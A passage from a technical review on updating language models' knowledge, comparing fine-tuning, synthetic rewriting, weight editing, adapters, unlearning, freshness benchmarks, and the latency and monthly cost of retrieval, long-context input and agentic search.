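accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 · K − 8.3 · U

K is the share of the training set made up of known examples that the model has learned, and U is the share made up of unknown examples that it has learned. If half of the examples are unknown, a model that has learned only the known half should score about 40.6%, and one that has learned all of them should score about 36.4%.

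Stopping early therefore protects old knowledge, but mainly because the model hasn't yet learned the new facts. That is fine for a developer teaching a model to follow instructions, but it doesn't help one who wants to add recent facts, such as who became president last month.

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to avoid most of this damage. The researchers fine-tuned open models with up to 8 billion weights on 8,000 known facts and 8,000 unknown ones. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the smallest model, Qwen 2.5-1.5B, 94.6% of the new facts, but its accuracy on other facts it already knew peaked at 93% and then dropped by about 15 points.

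Their remedy, self-distillation, uses a copy of the model saved after one pass over the known facts. As training continues, the algorithm minimises

error on the training examples + λ · difference from the copy's token probabilities

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The model can still learn the new answers, but it pays for changing its predictions more than necessary. This reduced the loss of old knowledge to about 2 points, while the share of new facts learned stayed within 1.5 points of ordinary fine-tuning. A cruder remedy, training only the model's attention layers, also protected old knowledge, but the model then learned just 1% of the new facts.

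Kaplan and colleagues also investigated why the damage occurs. After they taught a model that an invented city called Bergadena is in Greece, it made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When they gave the invented places random codes for names, the model forgot almost nothing, even after a million new facts. The damage seems to depend less on the number of new facts than on how much they resemble old ones. If so, most real updates are risky, because a fact about a new president of Peru closely resembles the facts about previous ones.

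This work weakens the older conclusion that fine-tuning on new facts necessarily makes a model less reliable. But the score for new facts came from the training questions, so it shows that the model memorised the answers, not that it could use them in a different context.

### Rewriting a corpus hundreds of times

If a few paraphrases help, far more rewriting might help a lot. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, tried this with 265 articles and short books, about 1.3 million tokens in total. In their method, EntiGraph, GPT-4 first lists the people, places and concepts in a document, then writes a new text explaining how each pair or group of three is related in that document. This produced 455 million tokens, about 350 times the length of the originals.

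They trained Llama 3 8B on the new text and tested it on 4,609 questions about the documents, each with four options.

| Model | Without documents | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 39.5% | 60.4% |
| Llama 3 8B after EntiGraph training | 56.2% | 62.6% |

Training gave the model about 80% of the improvement that retrieval did, and using both was slightly better than retrieval alone. Training on the original documents without rewriting them made the model worse. Adding more simple paraphrases helped much less than adding more EntiGraph text.

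It may seem odd that rewriting helps, since it adds no information. The researchers' explanation is that a document may connect A with B on one page and B with C on another, without ever connecting A with C. A model trained to predict the document's next token can learn the two stated links and miss the third. A text about A and C makes that link explicit. They express this in a simplified mathematical model, in which accuracy after t rounds of rewriting is roughly

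p + C · (1 − Σ μₖ · (1 − aₖ)ᵗ)

Here p is the share of links that the documents state directly, and C reflects the share that a reader could deduce. Some links appear in the rewritten text sooner than others, so μₖ is the proportion that the model learns at rate aₖ. As t grows, the sum shrinks towards zero and accuracy approaches p + C. More rewriting can't teach the model a fact that doesn't follow from the documents. The curve fits the measured results closely, although the experiment only went up to 455 million tokens.

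A later training method beat retrieval on the same questions. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Mixed Training*, found that existing methods, including EntiGraph, stopped improving before they matched retrieval, even with 700 million tokens. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on equal amounts of rewritten documents and questions with explained answers. It scored 67.0% without documents, against about 65% for the original model with retrieval. Writing each new document around a particular question increased the lead slightly.

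Han and colleagues tested the full recipe on two models and three collections (stories, medical records and financial reports), and it beat retrieval in five of the six combinations. Adding retrieval to the trained models improved results further, and their average accuracy was 9.1% higher in relative terms than that of the original models with retrieval. In contrast, Ovadia and colleagues found that training made their models worse at using retrieval. The newer recipes use much more varied text and mix in some general web text to limit forgetting, which may explain the difference.

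Training can now match retrieval on a small corpus, but it is still an awkward way to keep a model up to date. Han and colleagues' 700 million tokens amount to about 2.6 million for each document, and a model has to write all of them before training can start. Adding a document to an index requires only computing its embeddings. Larger models need less rewriting, though. Han and colleagues estimate that a model with 14 billion weights needs 102 times the original text to match retrieval, while one with 1.7 billion needs 813 times.

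Both studies also used fixed collections, so neither tested what happens when a document changes after the model has learned it. For example, training a model on hundreds of rewritten texts about President Balcázar might make his name harder to replace later.

### Editing one fact at a time

Weight editing is an attempt to change a single fact directly. The best-known methods, ROME and MEMIT, first locate the layers of the model that seem to supply the fact. They treat a matrix of weights in such a layer, W, as a kind of lookup table. A list of numbers k stands for the subject, such as Peru's presidency, and multiplying it by W gives another list, which leads the model to "Balcázar". The method calculates a new matrix W′ such that

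W′k = v′, and W′kᵢ ≈ Wkᵢ for other subjects kᵢ

where v′ is a list that leads to "Fujimori". Other methods fine-tune a small part of the model (FT-M) or store the edits in added components (GRACE and WISE).

Researchers had reported success rates of around 96% for model-editing methods. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) repeated the tests under realistic conditions, using questions the models had originally answered wrongly. Six methods averaged a 38.5% success rate on Llama 2 7B.

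Most of the gap came from two features of the usual test. After each token, the test gives the model the correct token to continue from, whatever the model predicted, so one mistake can't lead to another. It also cuts the answer off at the length of the correct one. Neither is possible in ordinary use, where nobody has the correct answer in advance. When the researchers let an edited model finish by itself, it correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in physics, then repeated his name over and over. In other cases, it added something false after the right answer.

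The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B. The last two columns come from a harder test, in which the researchers made 1,000 edits one after another.

| Method | Usual test, one edit | Realistic test, one edit | Realistic test, 1,000 edits | Unrelated knowledge kept after 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100% | 56.0% | 22.9% | 0.4% |
| ROME | 98.7% | 69.1% | 0.1% | 0% |
| MEMIT | 96.7% | 64.9% | 0% | 0% |
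| GRACE | 99.9% | 1.8% | 2.2% | 100% |
| WISE | 91.0% | 12.1% | 7.2% | 10.4% |

Even on the usual, lenient test, ROME's success rate after 1,000 edits was 3.4% and MEMIT's was zero. It may be fair to count a repeated correct answer as a success after a single edit, since software could cut off the repetition, but repetition doesn't explain the collapse after 1,000. Each new edit disturbed earlier ones, and later edits also became less likely to work. GRACE preserved everything else the model knew, but only because its edits had almost no effect.

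A thousand edits is a small number compared with the changes made to a real database. In *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) turned five months of changes to Wikidata, a public database of facts, into WikiBigEdit, a benchmark of more than 500,000 questions and answers. The editing methods ROME and MEMIT broke down within a few hundred edits. WISE lasted longer, but within 10,000 edits its accuracy had fallen back to the level before editing.

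Thede and colleagues compared these methods with a simple retrieval system, which stored the new questions and answers and fetched the two closest matches to each test question. It was almost perfect on the original questions because the index contained them word for word. In fairer tests, it scored 78.6% on reworded questions and 66.2% on questions rewritten in the style of a character such as a pirate or a detective. Accuracy on older facts fell as the index grew, because the search returned more irrelevant entries. Changing an index can therefore cause a kind of forgetting too, even though the model stays the same.

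Retrieval gave little help with questions that combined two facts. For example, the database contains the facts that the podcast is named after the iPod and that Apple makes the iPod. A question about who makes the product that podcasts are named after mentions neither Apple nor the iPod, so the second fact is hard to find. The search found both facts for only 10% of such questions, and even then the models often failed to combine them. The models were small and used a single search. An agent that searched again after finding the first fact would probably do better.

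Editing methods have since improved. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) points out that earlier tests trained a model on one fact until the model had learned it perfectly, then moved to the next, so that each fact interfered with the others. Going through all the facts repeatedly in small batches, as in ordinary training, turned fine-tuning from a weak method into one of the best. This is harder for a news service to do because its new facts don't arrive all at once.

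The number of edits a model can take still varies widely. *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres* (2025) reports tests with 15,000 edits on Llama 3 8B but only 5,000 on Qwen2.5 7B, because beyond that point every method left Qwen worse than before editing. In *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026), a method built for a different purpose scored 67.3% overall after 20 edits to Llama 3.1 8B, but 59.2% after 40. Editing may be useful for a few urgent corrections to an open model, but none of these results suggests that it could replace an index whose contents change every day.

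### Adapters and trained caches

Some methods keep new knowledge in a separate file, such as an adapter, which is a small set of extra weights trained while the model's original weights stay fixed. Thede and colleagues trained adapters on their eight batches of Wikidata changes in order. This worked well for about the first 100,000 facts, then accuracy fell to its starting level or below. When they blended the adapter's weights after each batch instead of just continuing to train, the model forgot very little and outperformed all the specialised editing methods. It still did much worse than retrieval, except on questions that combined two facts.

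A more modular design trains one adapter for each document. The system still searches for documents relevant to a question, but it loads their adapters instead of, or as well as, their text. *Towards In-Parameter Memory Augmentation for Large Language Models* (2026) cites several versions of this design under the name parametric retrieval-augmented generation. An operator could replace one document's adapter without changing the others, which avoids the interference that ruins sequential edits.

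A trained cache works in a similar way. When a model reads a text, it stores intermediate results so that it doesn't have to process the text again for every new token. *Cartridges* (2025) proposes training a compact substitute for these results in advance, using practice questions that a model writes about the document. Some cover names, numbers and dates, and others also require outside knowledge, such as the name of a chief executive's spouse. Both designs could suit a long, rarely changed manual that many people consult. If a page changes daily, the training would have to run again each day, whereas an ordinary index needs only the new text.

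### Removing a fact

Operators also need to delete information, for example because a source was wrong, a licence has expired or somebody has a legal right to erasure. With retrieval, an easy first step is to remove the document from the knowledge base, which doesn't require retraining the model (*(De)-Indexing and the Right to be Forgotten*, 2025). The system can then no longer retrieve or cite it.

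Deleting a document from the index doesn't guarantee that the information is gone. Other documents may repeat it, and the model may have learned it in training. If a newspaper removes an article about a man's old conviction, its chatbot can no longer link to the article but might still describe the crime from memory. Deletion is far more reliable for private documents that the model never trained on, such as a company's personnel files.

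Removing a fact from the weights is much harder. In machine unlearning, developers train a model further so that it stops producing certain material, while trying to preserve everything else. Even when this appears to work, the knowledge can return. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reports that, on a set of news articles, models kept about 13% of the targeted knowledge after unlearning, but had about 54% of it after 4-bit compression, a common way to make models cheaper to run.

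Compression rounds each weight to one of a small number of values. According to *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026), unlearning may change each weight of Llama 3.1 8B by only around 0.000001, while the rounding steps are about 0.00084 wide. Most of the altered weights therefore round to the same values as the originals, which undoes the unlearning. The paper's solution is to require a minimum size for each change. *KUDA* (2026) describes another method whose results mostly survived compression.

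Further training can also restore knowledge that a model has unlearned. In one test in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), unlearning reduced a model's score on the targeted material from 78.9 to zero, and brief retraining raised it back to 78.2. The other recovery attempts on this model, including adversarial prompts and 4-bit compression, did not reverse the forgetting. A model that scores zero after unlearning may therefore still hold the information in its weights. This matters most for open models, which anyone can retrain.

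### Benchmarks of changing facts

FreshQA is the best-known test of whether a system gives up-to-date answers. Its questions have answers that never change, change slowly or change fast, and some of the questions contain a false premise. Its maintainers publish new versions with updated answers.

A high score on FreshQA no longer shows that a system has searched well. *LiveNewsBench* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro answered 74.3% of FreshQA's questions correctly without internet access. The same model got 46.5% on the harder SealQA-Hard and 20.5% on LiveNewsBench's own questions, which come from recent news. Newer models have learned many of the answers to older tests, including some that were meant to be recent. To test whether an update has reached users, an operator needs questions about events after the model's cutoff.

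Search still helps on FreshQA. *Decoupling Search from Reasoning* (2026) compared search tools on five models, and each model was most accurate with its own built-in search. But search may help least with fast-changing facts, where it is needed most. *Search From the Start* (2026) gives results for two very small models, each with 1.4 billion weights, one of which had learned to search during its initial training. On facts that never change, the searching model scored 42.6% and the other scored 17.6%. On fast-changing facts, they scored 9.1% and 5.3%, a difference within the margin of error. Much larger models would score higher on both kinds of facts, so only the pattern is relevant here.

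A model can also answer wrongly when it has the right page. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini on questions from FreshQA and two other sets while controlling the evidence it received. With only the correct evidence, the model answered 70.8% correctly. In four less favourable conditions, its accuracy ranged from 64.6% down to 34.0%. Filtering the evidence first raised the lowest figure to 43.1% but slightly lowered some of the others. Judging by the percentages, the test used only 144 questions, so small differences could be due to chance, but the drop from 70.8% to 34.0% is far too large for that.

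### What a new index leaves unchanged

In the EntiGraph experiment, the search found the right article for 99.6% of the questions, but Llama 3 8B answered only 60.4% correctly. GPT-4, given the whole article, answered 86.1% correctly. Some of that gap may come from GPT-4 seeing the full text instead of selected passages, but most of it is probably due to differences in reading comprehension. More or newer documents could hardly have helped Llama, because the search already found the right article almost every time.

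A specialised subject can therefore require training even when the index is complete. A model may retrieve the relevant clause of a tax treaty but not interpret it as a tax lawyer would. Han and colleagues' results support combining training with retrieval, since their trained models made better use of retrieved text. Part of what those models learned was a general skill, because adding practice questions about medical records to rewritten versions of stories improved their answers about the stories.

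New vocabulary can also make the search fail, because an encoder that wasn't trained on a company's product names or a field's abbreviations may place them near the wrong texts. Lewis and colleagues found that training the question encoder for the task raised accuracy on one set of real search questions from 41.2% to 44.0%. An operator can often get some of the same benefit with less work by adding keyword search.

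Finally, a new document makes no difference if the model never searches or if it answers from conflicting memory instead. The operator can require a search for questions about things that change, such as offices, prices and laws, but someone has to anticipate which questions those are. Requiring a search for every question avoids that problem but can add errors on well-known facts.

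## Measurements of response time and cost

Requiring a search for every question also makes every answer slower and more expensive. In most systems, most of the extra time and money goes to the language model reading the search results, rather than to the search itself.

### Where the time goes

*RAGMark* (2026) timed each step of a retrieval pipeline, from embedding the question to writing the answer. The pipeline ran on two Nvidia A100 graphics processors and used Llama 3 8B and an index of 9.2 million Wikipedia passages that averaged 216 words. The table gives times in milliseconds.

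| Step | No retrieval | Ten passages | Ten passages, then reranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding and search | 0 | about 35 | about 35 |
| Reranking | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| Reading the prompt, up to the first word | 64 | 322 | 165 |
| Writing the rest of the answer | 84 | 204 | 128 |
| Total | 148 | about 560 | about 350 |

Using ten retrieved passages added more than 400 milliseconds to the response time, with embedding and search taking less than a tenth of that. Although the reranker was an extra step, it saved time by passing on only the best few passages, which roughly halved the reading. It also cut the energy the main processor used per question from 158 to 76 joules. The answers' overlap with the reference answers hardly changed.

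*ShiftRAG* (2026) reports a similar split for a slower system, which took 2.79 seconds per question. The system spent 0.13 seconds encoding the question, 0.02 searching and 2.64 generating the answer.

Both systems kept the index on their own machines. *Predictive Prefetching for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives search times of 50 milliseconds for a local database and 500 milliseconds for an outside service. If a search took 500 milliseconds and the other steps took as long as they did in RAGMark, search would account for nearly half of the total time, so search speed matters more for operators that use an outside service.

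### Why a long input delays the first word

A model has to process the whole prompt before it can produce the first token of its answer. *SIFT* (2026) calls this the prefill phase, and engineers usually report its duration as the "time to first token".

The prefill involves two kinds of work. The first grows in proportion to the length of the input, because each token requires about two arithmetic operations per model weight. Ten of the Wikipedia passages contain roughly 2,900 tokens, so a model with 8 billion weights needs about 46 trillion operations to process them. An A100 can do at most 312 trillion operations a second, so this work takes at least about 0.15 seconds. The measured time was about twice that.

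The second kind of work is attention, in which the model compares each token with the ones before it. This work grows with the square of the input length. *Retrieval from Within* (2026) gives the work of reading a whole corpus of N tokens as proportional to (N + q)², where q is the length of the question, and the work of reading k retrieved chunks of c tokens each as proportional to (q + kc)². If the corpus has 100,000 tokens and the chunks total 5,000, reading the corpus takes about 20 times as much of the first kind of work and 400 times as much attention work.

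A model takes more time per token to write than to read. It can process all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, but it has to run through its weights again for each token it writes. A long prompt also slows writing, because each new token attends to all the tokens before it.

### Very large indexes and extra models

Search takes a larger share of the work when the index is very large. *RAGO* (Jiang, Alonso and colleagues, 2025) simulated a data centre with 64 billion passages, about 3,000 times as many as Lewis and colleagues used. With a model of 8 billion weights, search made up 86% of the total work when the prompt and answer had 128 tokens each, and 31% when the prompt had 2,048 tokens and the answer 512.

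These percentages are closer to shares of the operator's bill than to shares of the time a user waits, because Jiang and colleagues multiplied each step's time by the hardware it occupied. They put the wait for a single search at about 10 milliseconds with 32 servers. The shares also depend on the model, and with 405 billion weights, generation still accounted for a larger share than search.

At the other extreme, the simulation had a user upload one long document and ask about it. Search took less than 1% of the time, and computing the document's embeddings became the slowest step.

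Adding a reranker barely changed the time to first token, but adding a model that rewrote the user's question before the search made it 2.4 times as long, because that model had to generate text first. Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic RAG worth it?*, measured the same effect in a working system, where the rewriter drafted a short imaginary answer to use as the search query. Writing this draft and writing the real answer each took 45% to 50% of the total time, while search took at most 5% and reranking at most 2%.

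*RAG-Stack* (2026) warns that such measurements do not transfer from one system to another. An operator can expect the model to usually account for most of the response time, but has to time its own system to find the actual share.

### What agentic search adds

An agent that searches in rounds repeats most of these steps. With n rounds, the response time is roughly

n × (thinking + writing a query + searching + reading the results) + writing the answer

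In *LatentRAG*, Zheng and Worring (2026) timed each part for a single search and for Search-R1, an open agent. Both searched the full 2018 Wikipedia. The table gives average times in milliseconds over seven sets of questions.

| Step | Single search | Search-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | 50 | 108 |
| Writing out its reasoning | – | 4,021 |
| Writing search queries | – | 803 |
| Searching | 91 | 210 |
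| Writing the answer | 218 | 231 |
| Total | 359 | 5,372 |

The agent took 15 times as long, although it probably made only two or three searches per question, judging by its search time. It spent 90% of that time writing text the user never needs to see. The slowest 1% of questions each took almost 17 seconds or longer.

Running Search-R1 on vLLM, a program designed to serve models quickly, cut its average time to 1,506 milliseconds. Zheng and Worring did not time the single search on vLLM, so the ratio between the two on the same software remains unknown. Their own method, in which the model reasons and searches with internal lists of numbers instead of words, took 593 milliseconds with similar accuracy but left no readable record of what the agent had looked for. Translating the numbers back into words raised the time to 1,970 milliseconds.

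The number of model calls predicts the delay well. *A2RAG* (2026) compared its agent with IRCoT, an older method that alternates reasoning and searching, on two sets of questions that need several steps. IRCoT averaged 3.5 calls and 4.8 seconds on the first set, and 4.2 calls and 5.6 seconds on the second. The newer agent averaged 2.0 calls and 2.7 seconds on the first, and 2.3 calls and 3.2 seconds on the second. Both methods took between 1.3 and 1.4 seconds per call on both sets, so the newer agent was faster because it made fewer calls.

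The number of tokens read can grow faster than the number of rounds, because the agent rereads its earlier results each time. If every round adds 5,000 tokens, the agent reads 5,000 + 10,000 + 15,000 + 20,000 + 25,000 = 75,000 tokens over five rounds, unless the software stores and reuses the earlier work.

Whether repeated searching is worthwhile depends on the questions. *AgenticRAG* (2026) tested an agent for searching company documents, which made between four and five tool calls per question on average. On BRIGHT, a set of difficult search problems, the agent used 2.6 times as many tokens as a single search and raised the share of relevant documents ranked first from 8% to 50%. On questions about long financial filings, it used 7.8 times as many tokens and answered 92% correctly. The model scored 94% when given the right evidence directly, so imperfect searching lowered the agent's score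 by only about two points.

Ferrazzi and colleagues found much less benefit from using an agent. Their agent used about three times as many input tokens as a fixed pipeline, nearly twice as many output tokens and 1.5 times as much time. That time ratio was far below the 15 in Zheng and Worring's test, partly because Ferrazzi's pipeline included the slow rewriter. On financial questions, with the largest model they tested, an automatic judge accepted 91.8% of the agent's answers and 95.5% of the pipeline's. The agent searched a second time in only 10% of cases, and about half of the documents it then found were the same as before. For simple questions, an agent's flexibility would therefore add cost and bring little benefit.

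### A formula for the monthly cost

The cost that retrieval adds to a question-answering service in a month is

Q · (k · c · p + s) + U

where Q is the number of questions, k the number of chunks per question, c the tokens per chunk, p the price of one input token, s the fee for searching and U the monthly upkeep.

Suppose a service answers 100,000 questions a month and adds ten retrieved chunks of 500 tokens to each. At an assumed $2 per million input tokens, the 5,000 extra tokens cost one cent per answer, or $1,000 a month. The operator runs its own index, so it pays no search fee but spends $2,000 a month on upkeep. Retrieval then costs $3,000 a month. Retraining the model four times a month instead would be cheaper only if each run, including testing, cost less than $750.

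Model prices vary widely and change often, so the table repeats the calculation for a cheaper and a more expensive model.

| Price per million input tokens | Reading the chunks | Total with upkeep | Break-even cost per retraining run |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | $250 | $2,250 | $563 |
| $2 | $1,000 | $3,000 | $750 |
| $10 | $5,000 | $7,000 | $1,750 |

An outside search service adds a fee. Xie and colleagues, basing their cost measure on typical prices, count one search as equal in cost to 2,000 input tokens. At $2 per million input tokens, search fees add $400 a month, which raises the break-even to $850.

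The $2,000 for upkeep matters most, and little of it is likely to be for hardware. Ferrazzi and colleagues paid $0.09 an hour for their database server and $0.05 an hour for their application server, or about $100 a month in total. The rest would mostly pay for people's time.

The comparison is also generous to retraining. An operator that retrains a model usually has to host it as well. At the $1.90 an hour that Ferrazzi and colleagues quote for a suitable server, hosting costs about $1,400 a month. If the retrieval design rents its model by the token and avoids this expense, the break-even falls from $750 to about $400. (A full comparison would also count the rented model's other charges.)

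The training text costs money too. The recipe by Han and colleagues that matched retrieval used about 2.6 million tokens of newly written text per document. Zheng and Worring note that OpenAI typically charges about six times as much for output tokens as for input tokens. At $12 per million output tokens, rewriting one document would cost $31, and a $750 budget would run out after 24 documents, before any training. A small open model could write the text for much less. Even then, a model retrained weekly would be up to a week out of date, and earlier experiments give little reason to expect it to match retrieval on facts that keep changing.

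Retrieval can also reduce costs if it allows an operator to use a smaller model. In a simulation by Jiang and colleagues, an 8-billion-weight model with retrieval handled 1.5 times as many questions per processor as a 70-billion-weight model without it. The saving was much smaller than the difference in size because the smaller model had to read 512 tokens per question instead of 32. Jiang and colleagues assumed, based on earlier research, that the two models give equally good answers.

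### Putting the whole corpus in the input

The simplest alternative is to give the model everything. At $2 per million tokens, filling a million-token input costs $2 per question, 200 times as much as ten chunks. But this design needs no index and therefore no upkeep for one. Under the formula, and with no search fee, it is cheaper than retrieval if the corpus has fewer than

k · c + U/(Q · p) tokens

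In the example, the limit is 5,000 + 10,000 = 15,000 tokens, or about 11,000 words. If the service answers only 1,000 questions a month, the limit rises to about a million tokens. A small law firm with one large case file might therefore save money by skipping retrieval, while a busy help desk with a much shorter manual would not.

Retrieval was much faster than putting the whole document in the input in a simulation, but not in timed requests. Jiang and colleagues calculated that, for a million-token document and a model with 70 billion weights, retrieval would produce the first word about 2,850 times sooner. *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy* (2026) timed real requests and reported median times of 2.8 seconds with the whole text in the input, 3.6 with keyword retrieval and 4.0 with retrieval by embeddings. The average times did not differ significantly over 324 paired observations. The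 paper suggests that network delays, answer length and caching, in which a provider reuses work from earlier requests, can outweigh the number of tokens. The simulation included none of these factors and assumed that the model would process the whole document from scratch. A user who puts a moderately long document in the input may notice no delay, even though the provider is doing more work.

*Retrieval Augmented Generation or Long-Context LLMs?* (2024) compared two designs, retrieval and putting the whole text in the input, on three models, including Gemini 1.5 and GPT-4. Using the whole text gave better results on average, provided that cost was no obstacle, but retrieval was far cheaper.

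A newer comparison suggests that the better choice depends on the question. In *Evaluating RAG approaches for Question Answering*, Agosti, D'Errico and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini about four documents totaling 161 pages. An automatic judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how well the supplied text supported it. The table gives average scores for one version of each design, with 60 questions of each type.

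| Design | Precise facts | General concepts | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole corpus in the input | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Basic retrieval | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Graph-based index | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Agent | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

When given the whole corpus, the model did about as well on concepts as it did with basic retrieval, but much worse on names, dates and numbers. These scores are more informative than the paper's overall ranking, which also counts how relevant the supplied text was. Agosti and colleagues set that part of the score at 0.5 for the whole-corpus design, which held its overall score down regardless of answer quality. The corpus was also small and the model old, so the table doesn't show how current models handle a million tokens. According to *Route Before Retrieve* (2026), most tests of long inputs stop at 128,000 tokens.

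### Storing the processed corpus

An operator can avoid most of the repeated reading by processing the corpus once and saving the model's intermediate results. For each question, the model then loads these results and processes only the question. Engineers call this cache-augmented generation when the stored corpus replaces retrieval. According to *LazyAttention* (2026), the remaining attention work is proportional to L · L′, where L is the length of the full input and L′ the length of the new part. For a 30-token question about a 100,000-token corpus, this is less than a thousandth of the attention work needed to process everything again.

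Most of the time saved is before the first token. The model still attends to the whole stored corpus for each later token, so long answers are still slower to generate than they would be with a short prompt.

The stored results also take up a lot of memory. For Llama 3.1 8B at the usual precision, the results for 100,000 tokens take up about 13 gigabytes. Based on Jiang and colleagues' figures, the embeddings for the same text would take up about 1.5 megabytes.

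Updating the cache is also awkward, because a token's stored results depend on its position and on the text before it. In the standard design, changing one page means processing everything after it again. LazyAttention applies position information only when the model uses a document, which lets an operator store documents separately and combine them as needed. Retrieval can then choose the documents, and the model can use their cached results instead of reading them again.

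If a provider charged a tenth of the normal price for cached input, the limit in the example above would rise from 15,000 to 150,000 tokens, not counting the cost of storage. Caching can therefore make retrieval unnecessary for longer documents, especially a handbook that many people consult and that rarely changes.

### Graphs, trees and plain text tools

A graph-based index stores facts as links, such as from a company to its founder and from the founder to a birthplace, so a search can follow them from one document to another. Building it is expensive because a language model has to read the whole corpus and extract the links. In the table above, it did best on precise facts and worst on general concepts, where it scored 0.74. A second version with more links per passage scored 0.83 on concepts.

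Answering from a graph can be very cheap. *LiteRAG* (2026) limits how far each search spreads through the graph, and its cost stayed at about 0.03 cents per question as the corpus grew from 40 to 1,280 documents. Methods that summarise large parts of the graph or send an agent through it were slower and more expensive. A corpus of 1,280 documents is small, so the result is only weak evidence of the cost with millions.

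*RIT-RAG* (2026) organises a corpus as a tree. It was 15.5 to 42.7 percentage points more accurate than ordinary retrieval on four sets of questions, but it took 17 to 26 seconds per question. An ordinary agent took 23 to 53 seconds. Ordinary retrieval cost only 0.2 to 0.5 cents per question, which makes it a strong choice for simple questions.

An agent can also replace embeddings with plain text tools, such as keyword search, a table of contents and a command that opens a page. This avoids cutting documents into chunks and keeping their embeddings up to date. PageIndex, one of the systems in the RIT-RAG comparison, works from tables of contents. It was the fastest agent, at 11 to 23 seconds, and on a collection of short documents it was the cheapest, at 1.6 cents per question. On a collection where the table of contents covered thousands of pages, it was the most expensive, at 29.9 cents.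 It was less accurate than RIT-RAG on all four sets, because it could not switch to another document after choosing one.

### Are retrieval pipelines obsolete?

Some engineers argue that long inputs and agents have made the usual pipeline of chunks, embeddings and rerankers unnecessary. Their case has become stronger now that models accept a million tokens, caching removes much of the cost of rereading the same text, and agents can recover from a bad first search. A fixed pipeline also has more parts that can fail, and cutting a document into chunks can separate a sentence from the context that explains it.

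One reply is that an encyclopedia is far too big for a million-token input, and a large company's files or a news archive may be too. An agent with plain text tools can work on a corpus of any size, but it is still retrieving documents. Once the corpus is too large to scan for each question, the agent's keyword search needs an index as well.

Price is another obstacle. The table prices the token counts from the AgenticRAG tests and the earlier examples at $2 per million tokens. It treats every token as input, which understates the cost of the agents because they also produce output tokens.

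| Design | Tokens per question | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Ten retrieved chunks | 5,000 | 1 cent |
| Agent on difficult search problems | 52,300 | 10 cents |
| Agent on financial filings | 114,800 | 23 cents |
| Million-token corpus in the input | 1,000,000 | $2 |

Falling prices would reduce these amounts but not the ratios between them. At 100,000 questions a month, the difference between one cent and 23 cents per question adds up to $22,000 a month. For an analyst who asks ten questions a day, it adds up to $2.20 a day, which is trivial compared with the value of a better answer.

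Access rights may be the hardest problem to avoid. In many organisations, each employee is allowed to read only some of the documents. A search can filter out forbidden documents before they reach the model. If the whole corpus is in the input, the operator has to rely on the model not to reveal restricted text, or prepare a separate input or cache for every combination of permissions. Agents avoid this problem if their tools enforce the same permissions as a search would.

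The claim that retrieval is obsolete is therefore right for small, stable collections that all users are allowed to read, especially if they ask few questions. It is also partly right about pipelines that search only once, which do badly on questions with several steps. For large collections with many users, the realistic choice is between retrieval methods, and a fast index remains useful as one of an agent's tools.

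### Searching only when needed

Selective retrieval saves time and money by skipping the search when the model can answer without it. The operator can train or configure a separate router to decide when to search, or leave the decision to the model. For each of three document collections, Ferrazzi and colleagues compared the two methods on 500 questions that required the collection and 500 that did not. Their router compared a new question's embedding with those of example questions of both kinds. The table shows, as a percentage, how often each method searched when a question required it.

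| Collection | Router | Model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Personal finance | 95.1% | 97.7% |
| English grammar forum | 94.7% | 100% |
| Checking claims against Wikipedia | 84.4% | 49.3% |

The model was slightly better on the two narrow subjects but skipped about half of the necessary searches on general facts. It may have skipped them because claims about well-known people and places resembled facts in its memory. This is more likely than the explanation Ferrazzi and colleagues give, that the model searched too often. Their figures, combined with their measure of overall accuracy, imply that about 94% of the searches it made were appropriate.

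Missed searches reduce accuracy. In the earlier example of a product with equal numbers of obscure and well-known questions, searching only for the obscure half gave an error rate of 12.6%. If a router never searches for the well-known half and searches for only 84.4% of the obscure half, the error rate is 14.1%. Searching for every question gives the same error rate but takes more than twice as many searches. If the router searches for only 49.3% of the obscure half, the error rate rises to 17.6%. These figures are only illustrative, because the questions that needed no search in the experiment were off-topic rather than well known.

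Skipping half of the searches may save less money than expected. In the cost example, it saves $500 of the $3,000, because upkeep stays the same. The gain in speed is more noticeable, because when the model skips a search, users don't wait for it to read ten chunks.

Self-Route, introduced in *Retrieval Augmented Generation or Long-Context LLMs?*, has the model first try to answer from retrieved chunks. The model receives the full text only if it judges that the chunks don't contain the answer. If the chunks total 5,000 tokens, the full text has 100,000 and 30% of questions need it, the average is 5,000 + 0.3 × 100,000 = 35,000 tokens per question, about a third of the number used when every question gets the full text. The paper reports accuracy comparable to that of always using the full text, at a much lower cost. The method fails when the model answers confidently from incomplete chunks,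 because it then never receives the full text.

Operators can also cap the number of searches. The system in *Quantifying the Accuracy and Cost Impact of Design Decisions* (2026) shows the model how many searches and tokens it has left and blocks calls beyond the limit. A cap prevents an agent from running up a large bill on a question that has no answer, but it doesn't help the agent recognise such a question. Xie and colleagues tried several ways to reduce needless searching, but each helped only partly.

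## What operators report about keeping a retrieval system working

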